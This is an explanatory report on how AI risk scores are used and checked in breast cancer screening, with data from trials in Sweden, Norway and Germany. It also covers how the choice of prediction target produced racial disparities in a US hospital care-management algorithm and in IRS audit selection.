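Interval cancers are also rare, so a small programme can't learn much from counting its own. At the control group's rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers among them, but chance alone could produce anything from about 9 to 26. A 20% increase, the most that MASAI's margin allowed, would add only three or four, which the clinic couldn't distinguish from chance variation in a single year.

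An interval cancer does not always mean that a radiologist made a mistake, because the tumour may have been invisible on the mammogram or started growing afterwards. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Conversely, if a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour that grows so slowly that the next screening finds it, that tumour does not count as an interval cancer.

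To judge a review threshold, a programme needs to know the scores of the scans that preceded interval cancers, and whether a second reader could have seen signs of cancer on them.

### Where the missed cancers score

Norway has data on both questions. Two radiologists there read each scan independently and without AI, and researchers later ran the software on stored images, so the scores could not have influenced which cancers the radiologists found.

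The largest of these studies, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), used a different program, Vara, and covered 1,017,208 scans from 2004 to 2021. The table shows how many cancers would fall below the threshold at different settings.

| Share of scans below the threshold | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
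| Lowest 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| Lowest 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |
| All scans | 5,977 | 1,812 |

The score works far better on the cancers that radiologists found than on those they missed. A hospital that tested its threshold only on the cancers radiologists found would conclude that the lowest-scoring 70% of scans contained 1.8% of cancers. When interval cancers are included, the figure is 9.4%.

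In MASAI about 92% of scans had a single reader, so the 90% row is the closest comparison. With that threshold, more than 60% of interval cancers would come from the scans with less review. This does not make the allocation wrong, because there are far more of those scans. They led to 1.2 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.8 in the top tenth. A second reading is more likely to catch a missed cancer in the top tenth if the tumours are about equally visible in both groups.

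The Norwegian figures also give a rough idea of what a second reader adds at low scores. Radiologists found 107 cancers among the lowest-scoring 70% of scans. In 40 of these cases, one radiologist rated the scan "negative" and the other "probably benign", which was enough to send it to a consensus meeting. With one reader chosen at random, the programme would have missed about 20 of the 40, or one cancer for every 36,000 second readings saved. It would probably have missed more, because the readers may have disagreed about other cancers too. Both radiologists rated 12 of the 107 as suspicious, so a single reader would have caught those. Even if the readers had disagreed about all the rest, the programme would have missed one cancer for every 15,000 second readings saved, far fewer than the average of one for every 2,300.

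This estimate assumes that radiologists read a low-scoring scan as carefully when the score is visible as when it is hidden, and there is a hint that they may not. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran MASAI's version of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian scans. Among those scoring 1 to 7, two radiologists without AI had found 0.4 cancers per 1,000. In MASAI, single readers who could see the score found 0.2 per 1,000 in the same band. They found six cancers in the first part of the trial, compared with about 12 expected at the Norwegian rate. The numbers are small, and the Swedish women were younger on average and were scanned on a different make of machine, so the gap may have nothing to do with the readers. The new analysis of the control group should provide a fairer comparison.

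In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe how three radiologists in Bergen re-examined the scans of 46 interval cancers to see whether the cancers had been visible. The scans came from a programme that used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers. A newer version of Transpara, 2.1, gave 19 of the 46 scans (41%) a score of 1 to 7. Scores this low could draw attention away from cancers that readers miss, but on 12 of those 19 scans the reviewers saw nothing that called for more tests, even though they knew where the tumour had later appeared. They classed eight of the 46 cancers as obvious misses, and only one of the eight had a score of 7 or less.

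Extra readers for low-scoring scans would therefore have found few of these cancers, and the software's marks would have had limited value too. The software placed its top mark on the tumour in 16 of the 46 cases. The reviewers had also seen an obvious or significant sign of cancer in only ten of those 16, so about a fifth of the interval cancers were realistic candidates for earlier detection with AI. These shares are imprecise because there were only 46 cases. The 41% could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 56%, and in Larsen and colleagues' larger sample of 200 interval cancers, the same version of the software gave 34% a score of 1 to 7.

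The Norwegian studies are only partly independent. Solveig Hofvind, who headed Norway's screening programme, co-wrote all three, as well as the MASAI papers. Lång and colleagues disclosed in 2023 that the cancer registry where Hofvind worked had a research agreement with Transpara's maker.

### How a software update moves women across the threshold

A new version of the software may score the same scan differently, so the choice of who gets a second reader can change even if a hospital keeps its threshold at 10. Larsen and colleagues measured this by running versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on the same 117,709 scans. Version 2.1 has a different design and was trained on more data.

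The newer version ranked the scans better, with AUROC rising from 0.908 to 0.928 when interval cancers were included. It gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers scored 10 hardly moved, from 45.0% to 44.5%, although many individual scores changed.

| | Scored 10 by both versions | Moved up to 10 | Moved down from 10 | Below 10 in both versions | Total |
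|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 | 737 |
| Interval cancers | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 | 200 |

Nearly a quarter of the interval cancers crossed the threshold after the update. Under MASAI's rules, 23 women would have gained a second reader and 24 would have lost one. The total number of interval cancers with a score of 10 only fell from 90 to 89, so a hospital that compared only the totals could have concluded that nothing had changed.

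Losing the second reader might have made no difference for many of the 24, since both radiologists had rated 20 of those scans negative. The 11 cancers found at screening that moved down are more worrying. Both radiologists had rated three of them as suspicious, yet the newer version scored them as lower risk than the old one had.

The update would also increase the workload. Version 2.1 gave 10.7% of scans a score of 10, up from 10.1%, which would mean 642 more second readings. It also gave a 10 to 963 women whom radiologists had called back but who turned out not to have cancer, up from 774. Radiologists who trust the higher scores might call more healthy women back. A hospital could keep the number of second readings constant by always sending the top 10% of scans to two readers, but the women in that 10% would still change because the new version ranks the scans differently.

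The same version can also behave differently in different places. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, had calibrated version 1.7 to give about a tenth of scans each score. In Norway 10.1% of scans scored 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% did. At the Norwegian rate, the trial would have needed about 1,550 more second readings. Other software has the same problem. In a British test of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, live use at 12 sites revealed a shift in the data, and the threshold had to be recalibrated. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared three types of machine and found that setting a separate threshold for each type reduced the number of flagged scans by nearly a third.

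Interval cancers appear too slowly to reveal such changes promptly. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI reported its interval cancers for version 1.7. A hospital that installs version 2.1 is therefore relying on a trial of version 1.7.

A faster check is to run the new version on old scans with known outcomes. The hospital can then see which cancers would gain or lose a second reader before it switches. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could test later versions against the trial's results. The check can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores and marks, so the hospital still has to follow its interval cancers after the update.

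## Breast screening in Germany: scans the software marks as normal

In the Swedish trial, a low score meant that one radiologist read the scan instead of two. German screening centres have tried a milder change. Two radiologists still read every scan, but software labels more than half of them "normal", and radiologists read those faster. The software's maker sees a case for having no radiologist read those scans.

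### Decision referral

The German software is based on decision referral, in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested this approach on stored mammograms from the German programme. Their model classified scans that scored below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and radiologists decided the rest.

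On its own, the model was less accurate than the average radiologist. On 82,851 scans from two centres that had not supplied any training data, it found 84.6% of the cancers, against 87.2% for a single radiologist, and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, against 93.4%. But it was much more accurate on scans with high confidence scores. When the researchers used the model's decisions only for those scans and kept the radiologists' original decisions for the rest, the combination found 89.8% of the cancers and correctly cleared 94.4% of healthy women. The model correctly cleared 63% of all scans without a radiologist.

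The test included only cancers that screening had found, so two radiologists working together would score 100% by definition. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which the programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers. Leibig's team couldn't tell how many of the cancers that screening missed the model would also have classed as normal. Vara, which sells the software, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

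### How PRAIM used the idea

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of Vara's software in everyday use. The study covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended 12 German centres between July 2021 and February 2023. In the screening programme, two radiologists read each scan, and it goes to a consensus conference if either finds it suspicious.

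In PRAIM the software never made the final decision. It scored every scan, but radiologists got its help only if they opened the scan in Vara's own viewer. The worklist labeled low-scoring scans "normal", and radiologists could open a separate list of only those scans to read them quickly. For the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, the viewer showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged such a scan unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining scans, about 40%, had neither a label nor an alert.

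The "normal" label can bias a radiologist's first look at a scan because it appears beforehand, unlike the alert, which appears only afterwards. Eisemann and colleagues accept this and write that the label may "exploit automation bias", the tendency to go along with a machine, and so reduce the number of healthy women called back.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan labelled normal, 30 seconds on one with no label, and 99 seconds on one suspicious enough for the alert. The averages were 39 seconds for normal-labelled scans and 67 for all others, so a minority took much longer than the median. The team could time only the radiologists who used Vara's viewer. Scans the software labels normal are probably quicker to read anyway, so the label may account for only part of the difference.

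### More cancers found, after a large correction

Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. Eisemann and colleagues put a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 59% of the AI group, only one reader used the software.

Some radiologists read the normal-labelled scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the choice was far from random. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't zoom all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. As a result, 59.4% of scans in the AI group had a "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so the AI group contained fewer cancers to find.

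This hid much of the difference between the groups. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. But among scans without a "normal" label, the published counts give 15.7 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 12.5 without it.

The researchers had to abandon their original analysis, so they estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given its label and the pair of radiologists who read it, and gave most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group. After this correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back was about the same. A placebo analysis, in which the software should have made no difference, estimated a difference of 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the correction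 could still be off by several percentage points.

More than half of the extra cancers were in situ tumours, which may never spread. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance.

The alert probably explains much of the increase. It appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of those alerts. As a result, 541 women were called back and 204 were diagnosed with cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. A second radiologist also read each scan and could have sent it to the consensus conference, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The corrected gain was 1.0 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with nearly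 all of the 204 being extra finds or with fewer than half. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

### Cancers found despite a "normal" label

If the label makes radiologists less careful, they should find fewer cancers among normal-labelled scans when they use the software. The software also scored the control group's scans, so the two groups can be compared.

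| Scans labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women called back | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 (0.05%) | 86 (0.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

The detection rate was 45% lower in the AI group. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers there instead of 20. But the numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

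Radiologists' freedom to choose their software is a bigger problem. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a scan labelled normal might switch to the usual program to zoom in and write the report. If the second reader wasn't using Vara's viewer either, any cancer they found would count towards the control group, and the AI group's rate would fall even if no one had been careless. Dense breasts, which make tumours harder to see, were also more common in the AI group (36%) than in the control group (31%). Eisemann and colleagues applied a correction to their main results, but it doesn't extend to these raw counts.

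The rest of the table also fits poorly with the idea that radiologists passed these scans without a careful look. They sent about the same share to a consensus conference in both groups, and called back a slightly larger share in the AI group. The gap appears only at the biopsy stage. Perhaps the label led radiologists to pick out the wrong scans, or the centres that used the software most were slower to order biopsies.

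Even if the label caused the whole gap, it would account for 16 missed cancers in a group where the alert led to 204 diagnoses. A programme could keep the alert and drop the label, which would avoid any misses the label causes but give up the faster reading.

These counts leave out cancers that neither radiologist saw. Hovda and colleagues' study of a million Norwegian scans, which also used Vara's software, suggests there are many more of those. It found 0.7 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the lowest-scoring half of scans and 0.9 in the lowest-scoring 70%. At those rates, around 200 interval cancers would follow the 262,055 scans labelled normal in PRAIM, compared with the 45 cancers that radiologists found in those scans.

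Eisemann and colleagues promised an analysis of interval cancers after two to three years. The last women attended in February 2023, so their two-year screening interval ended in February 2025. The University of Lübeck's page on the paper lists the project as finished, but no follow-up results seem to have come out by early December 2026. Until they do, PRAIM can't show whether the label leads radiologists to miss cancers they could have seen.

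### Experiments on readers' attention

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of self-selection because the researchers decide what each reader sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes one at a Swedish hospital. Three breast radiologists double-read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Six weeks later they read the same scans again, this time with a commercial AI program's scores and marks.

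| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 379 | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) | 261 (69%) |
| Healthy women cleared, of 379 | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) | 364 (96%) |

With the AI's help, the radiologists moved towards the AI's own results on both measures. They found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found. Individual readers changed a decision from suspicious to unsuspicious 168 times and made the opposite change only six times. Of the 168 reversals, 57 were on women who had cancer. Nearly all of them were on scans the reader had initially rated as doubtful.

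The size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening. With so many cancers among the scans, the radiologists had started flagging a third of the healthy women, and the AI brought them back towards normal practice. The AI was also wrong far more often than Vara's label. It cleared 31% of the cancers, while 1.6% of the cancers found in PRAIM were on scans labelled normal. Deferring to the label does harm only when the label is wrong, so a cautious threshold limits the harm even if radiologists trust the label completely.

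A newer experiment tracked radiologists' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly gave no warning, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and radiologists looked less, and for less time, at the cancer cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), which appears to cover the same study by Taib and colleagues, adds that false alarms did much less harm. Radiologists looked at those marks only briefly and still cleared most of the healthy women.

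The fall from 71% to 39% is a relative drop of 45%, the same as the gap in PRAIM's raw counts. The match is probably a coincidence, because most scans in PRAIM's AI group also had a reader who worked without the software.

Looking at less of the image isn't always harmful. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, summarises an earlier mammography experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support covered less of the breast but spent longer on the suspicious areas, and their accuracy improved. The software should work this way when its marks are right, but the narrower search is dangerous when a tumour is present and the software marks nothing.

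These experiments make it likely that a wrong "normal" label causes some missed cancers, but they can't show how many it causes in a programme like Germany's, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and radiologists know that real patients depend on them. A screening programme could measure the effect by hiding the label on a random selection of low-scoring scans and comparing how many cancers radiologists find with and without it. At PRAIM's rates, the comparison would need several hundred thousand low-scoring scans.

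### Counting the cancers on unread scans

If no radiologist reads the low-scoring scans, radiologists can't defer to the software's label, but they can't correct its mistakes either. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure the resulting harm in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They used 114,229 screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco, all of which radiologists had originally read. The open-source model Mirai scored each woman's risk of cancer within a year. Of the 864 cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the scans, radiologists had caught 716 at screening and missed 148.

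Suppose a hospital leaves U scans unread, and G of those women have cancer. Radiologists would have caught N of these cancers and missed the others anyway. Among the scans they still read, there are M cancers that they would ordinarily miss, and they now manage to find a share s of them. Bernstein and colleagues define three rates:

gross false omission = G / U

net false omission = N / U

adjusted net false omission = (N − sM) / U

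The gross rate is the ordinary false omission rate. The net rate counts only the cancers missed because nobody read the scan. The adjusted rate also offsets these with any extra cancers that radiologists find among the fewer scans they read.

The team compared two thresholds. The first cuts the caseload by 75% and leaves the scans of 223 women with cancer unread. Radiologists had caught 141 of these cancers. The gross rate, which counts all 223, is 0.26%, and the net rate, which counts only the 141, is 0.17%. The second threshold cuts the caseload by 36% and leaves the scans of 49 women with cancer unread, including 30 whose cancers radiologists had caught. Its gross rate is 0.12% and its net rate is 0.07%.

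These percentages look small, but the 141 lost cancers are 20% of everything the radiologists had found, and the 30 are 4%.

The 75% cut comes from Youden's J, a standard formula that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The formula gives the 864 women with cancer, as a group, the same weight as the 113,365 without it, so missing one cancer counts as much as reading 131 healthy women's scans unnecessarily. Reading 131 scans takes a radiologist less than three hours at the Swedish team's assumed pace of 50 an hour, and few hospitals would knowingly accept a missed cancer to save that time.

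A larger cut also misses more cancers for each reading saved. Leaving the lowest-scoring 36% of scans unread misses one cancer for every 1,370 readings saved. Raising the cut from 36% to 75% saves another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 cancers, or one for every 400 readings. Leaving scans unread also spares some healthy women a false alarm. Radiologists had called back 2,444 women without cancer from the lowest-scoring 36% and 5,803 from the lowest-scoring 75%. The 36% cut avoids 81 false alarms for each cancer missed, compared with 30 for the increase from 36% to 75%.

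### Whether readers could make up the losses

Bernstein and colleagues chose the 36% cut because the total number of missed cancers wouldn't rise if radiologists found 30% of the cancers they would otherwise miss among the remaining scans. There are 129 such cancers, so radiologists would find about 39 of them, and the total missed would fall by about nine after counting the 30 lost. The break-even share is 30 out of 129, or 23%. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds.

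| Cut in caseload | Cancers on unread scans | Of these, caught by radiologists | Missed cancers on scans still read | Share to find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 17 | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 50% | 98 | 56 | 106 | 53% |
| 61% | 150 | 93 | 91 | Impossible |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

With a cut of about 60% or more, even perfect reading of the remaining scans couldn't make up for the losses. With the 75% cut, the hospital would still be 75 cancers behind even if radiologists found all 66 cancers.

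Bernstein and colleagues say the 30% is purely illustrative. They suggest that radiologists might do better because they have fewer scans to read, a larger share of those scans contain cancer, or they know the software has kept those scans for review. The second reason is weak for the smaller cut, which raises the share of women with cancer only from 0.76% to 1.1%.

In the Swedish reader study, half of the women had cancer. The original screening radiologists had found 232 of the 379 cancers, and the study's radiologists found 307 without AI. The net gain of 75 is 51% of the 147 cancers originally missed, well above 30%, but the study's radiologists also flagged a third of the healthy women. Flagging a third of all scans at random would catch about a third of the missed cancers. Radiologists' flagging is unlikely to increase nearly that much when cancers rise from eight to 11 per 1,000 scans.

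Many missed cancers are also impossible to see on the scan. If only 20% to 30% of them left highly suspicious signs, as in the studies that the MASAI team cites, radiologists would have to spot nearly every clearly visible one to find 23% of the missed cancers. Even with the software's marks, MASAI had only 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could have been due to chance. A 30% gain from a shorter pile alone therefore looks optimistic. The 8% gain needed for a 21% cut is more plausible, though nobody has tested that either.

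The adjusted rate can also overstate the benefit of leaving scans unread, because it may include gains that don't depend on doing so. If radiologists find more cancers because they see the software's scores or marks, a hospital can get that benefit while still reading every scan. Only gains from the lighter workload or the changed mix of scans should count in favour of leaving scans unread.

### PRAIM's scans as candidates for no reading

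The same objection applies to a calculation in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-labelled scans in the AI group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. In a company article, *PRAIM*, Vara presents this as "a practical path forward" for programmes that are short of radiologists. Vara says its software is used at 40% of Germany's screening centres.

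But the gain comes from the scans that radiologists would still read, many of them with the help of the alert. Reading the normal-labelled scans as well raises the gain only from 16.7% to 17.6%, so the hospital gives up little by leaving them out. The loss may be understated, because it is based on the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those scans, and they may have relied on the label. The paper's figure for the saving, 56.7% of the reading workload, is overstated because normal-labelled scans are quick to read. At the average times recorded in the AI group, leaving them out would save about 43% of reading time.

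Vara's label is still a much better basis for leaving scans unread than Mirai's score. In PRAIM's control group, two radiologists reading each normal-labelled scan found one cancer for every 8,600 readings. European programmes pay for a second reader who finds one extra cancer in about 2,300 readings, so a programme could reasonably decide that its radiologists are more useful elsewhere. Reading the scans that Bernstein and colleagues' 36% cut leaves unread would have found one cancer for every 1,370 readings, a higher yield than those second readings. Part of the gap may be because Mirai forecasts a woman's risk over the coming year, while Vara's software looks for signs of cancer on the scan.

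The rate of cancers found in scans labelled "normal" could also change. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. As long as radiologists read every scan, a faulty update would show up within months as a rise in that rate. If nobody read the scans labelled "normal", the programme would have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, to detect the fault.

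## Patient care programmes and tax audits: scores that predict the wrong thing

A mammography score is meant to predict cancer, the thing radiologists look for, but many scores predict a stand-in that is easier to measure. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may rank them by how much their care will cost, and a tax authority may rank returns by one kind of error when other kinds cost it more. Two American studies measured how much the choice of target, the quantity a score predicts, can matter. Both cover older systems, with hospital data from 2013 to 2015 and tax returns mostly from 2014.

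### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients.

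The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider the programme. Scores below the 55th percentile prompted no review.

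The software predicted each patient's total medical costs. Costs are a reasonable stand-in for illness because sick people usually need more care. The predictions were also about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked only the score's calibration for costs would have found little wrong with it.

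### Comparing health at equal scores

The researchers then compared how ill patients with the same score were. Writing E for the average, they found that

E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, White]

E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, White]

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so laboratory results and blood-pressure readings are a useful second check. On these measures, Black patients with the same score as White patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

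Both lines can be true because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, as well as to discrimination, and to mistrust between Black patients and doctors. More accurate cost predictions would not help, since they would reproduce the difference in spending.

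To estimate the effect on places, the team repeatedly replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, in a simulation that ran until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the bias, but better software would probably raise the share by less. The simulation used patients' actual health, which software can only estimate in advance. It also brought in only Black patients, although there were presumably sick White patients below the threshold too.

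### What happened when the target changed

For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different target. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
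| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for about 40% more of the illness but about a quarter less of the spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues argue that even for a hospital that mainly wants to save money, avoidable costs or illness would be a better target than total costs. These programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, not by reducing costs across the board. Even the better targets are imperfect, because the hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and those may not always be the sickest.

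Doctors' review did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores, at the actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. The process therefore mostly missed sicker patients with the same scores. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame.

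The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the new target was still experimental, and they hoped to build it into a later version.

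Other researchers have since studied the same case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects which patients a model picks. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for detecting a biased target using data on only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. If the method works elsewhere, a hospital could use it to check its target before deploying a model.

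### How the IRS chose returns to audit

Obermeyer's team could compare patients' health at every score because the hospital kept records on them whether or not they joined the programme. A tax authority has no second outcome and, like a bank, learns only about the cases it investigates. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem with random audits. The first version came out in January 2023 and the final one appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

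The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, selected about one in 190 tax returns for 2014 for an ordinary audit (780,627 of 148 million). In recent years, at least 40% of its audits of individuals have involved people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit was worth up to $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children. It is refundable, so the government pays out any part that exceeds the tax someone owes.

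About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns were selected by a program called the Dependent Database, which combined rules with risk scores and used information such as birth records and custody decisions. No examiner reviewed its choices. The IRS conducted 94% of EITC audits by post, asking for evidence, such as proof that a child lived with the taxpayer, and generally refusing the credit if no reply arrived in time. About two-thirds of these audits took place before the IRS paid the refund, so families had to wait for the money. When the scores are misdirected, these burdens fall on people whom the IRS had less reason to audit.

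### Estimating audit rates without data on race

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race. The researchers estimated each person's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood, using

odds of being Black = p / (1 − p) × f × s × g

Here p is the Black share of the population, and f, s and g are how many times more common the first name, surname and neighbourhood are among Black people than among others. If p is 12.2% and f, s and g are 3, 2 and 4, the odds that the person is Black are about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true.

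The team then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the person in this example as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and compares its values at probabilities of 0 and 1, which gives a gap of 1.34 points.

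The first method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second overstates it if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability, perhaps because they are poorer. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found both patterns. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

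Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but in the main calculation this explained only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. Between 70% and 73% of the gap came from Black claimants being audited at a higher rate than other claimants, though other ways of dividing up the gap put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

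### What the random audits revealed

Each year the IRS also audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers and checks nearly every line of their returns. Between 2010 and 2014 it audited 71,878 returns this way. Because the IRS doesn't use risk scores to choose these returns, the sample shows what is wrong with the kinds of return it doesn't usually audit.

The researchers first used these audits to compare EITC claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. In every band, from no underpayment to the largest, the IRS had audited Black claimants at a higher rate. They then simulated audit selection on the random sample by ranking its EITC returns by different targets and selecting the top 1.45% each time, matching the real audit rate for claimants.

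| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice for 2014 returns | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

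The rows based on actual amounts are benchmarks, since the IRS can't know those amounts before an audit. The predictions use much the same information the IRS has. Ranking by predicted credit overclaims comes close to what the IRS did, while ranking by total underpayment reverses the gap. Government documents also describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for credits. Together these are good evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity.

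The target matters because different people make different errors. Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a child and receives $5,000 in credits. Another hides most of their business income, and so receives a $3,000 credit and avoids $15,000 in tax. A score for credit overclaims ranks the first return higher, although the second costs the government more than three times as much. In the random audits, about 27% of Black claimants had listed a dependant they weren't entitled to, compared with 16% of others. But non-Black claimants were about four times as likely to be among the top 1% of people underreporting business income.

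Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates help explain the errors about children. Under the credit's rules, people who live with an unmarried partner can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support that child.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Even with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points, but it was actually 1.96. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS used birth certificates to judge whether a claim was valid, and those for children on Black taxpayers' returns were more likely to lack information about the father. The hospital's cost predictions largely lacked this second fault.

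### Predicting any error or the amount owed

An agency must also decide whether its model should predict the chance that a return contains an error or the amount of tax underpaid. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 30% chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts errors would rank the first return higher, while one that predicts amounts would rank the second higher because its expected underpayment is $6,000, compared with $450 for the first.

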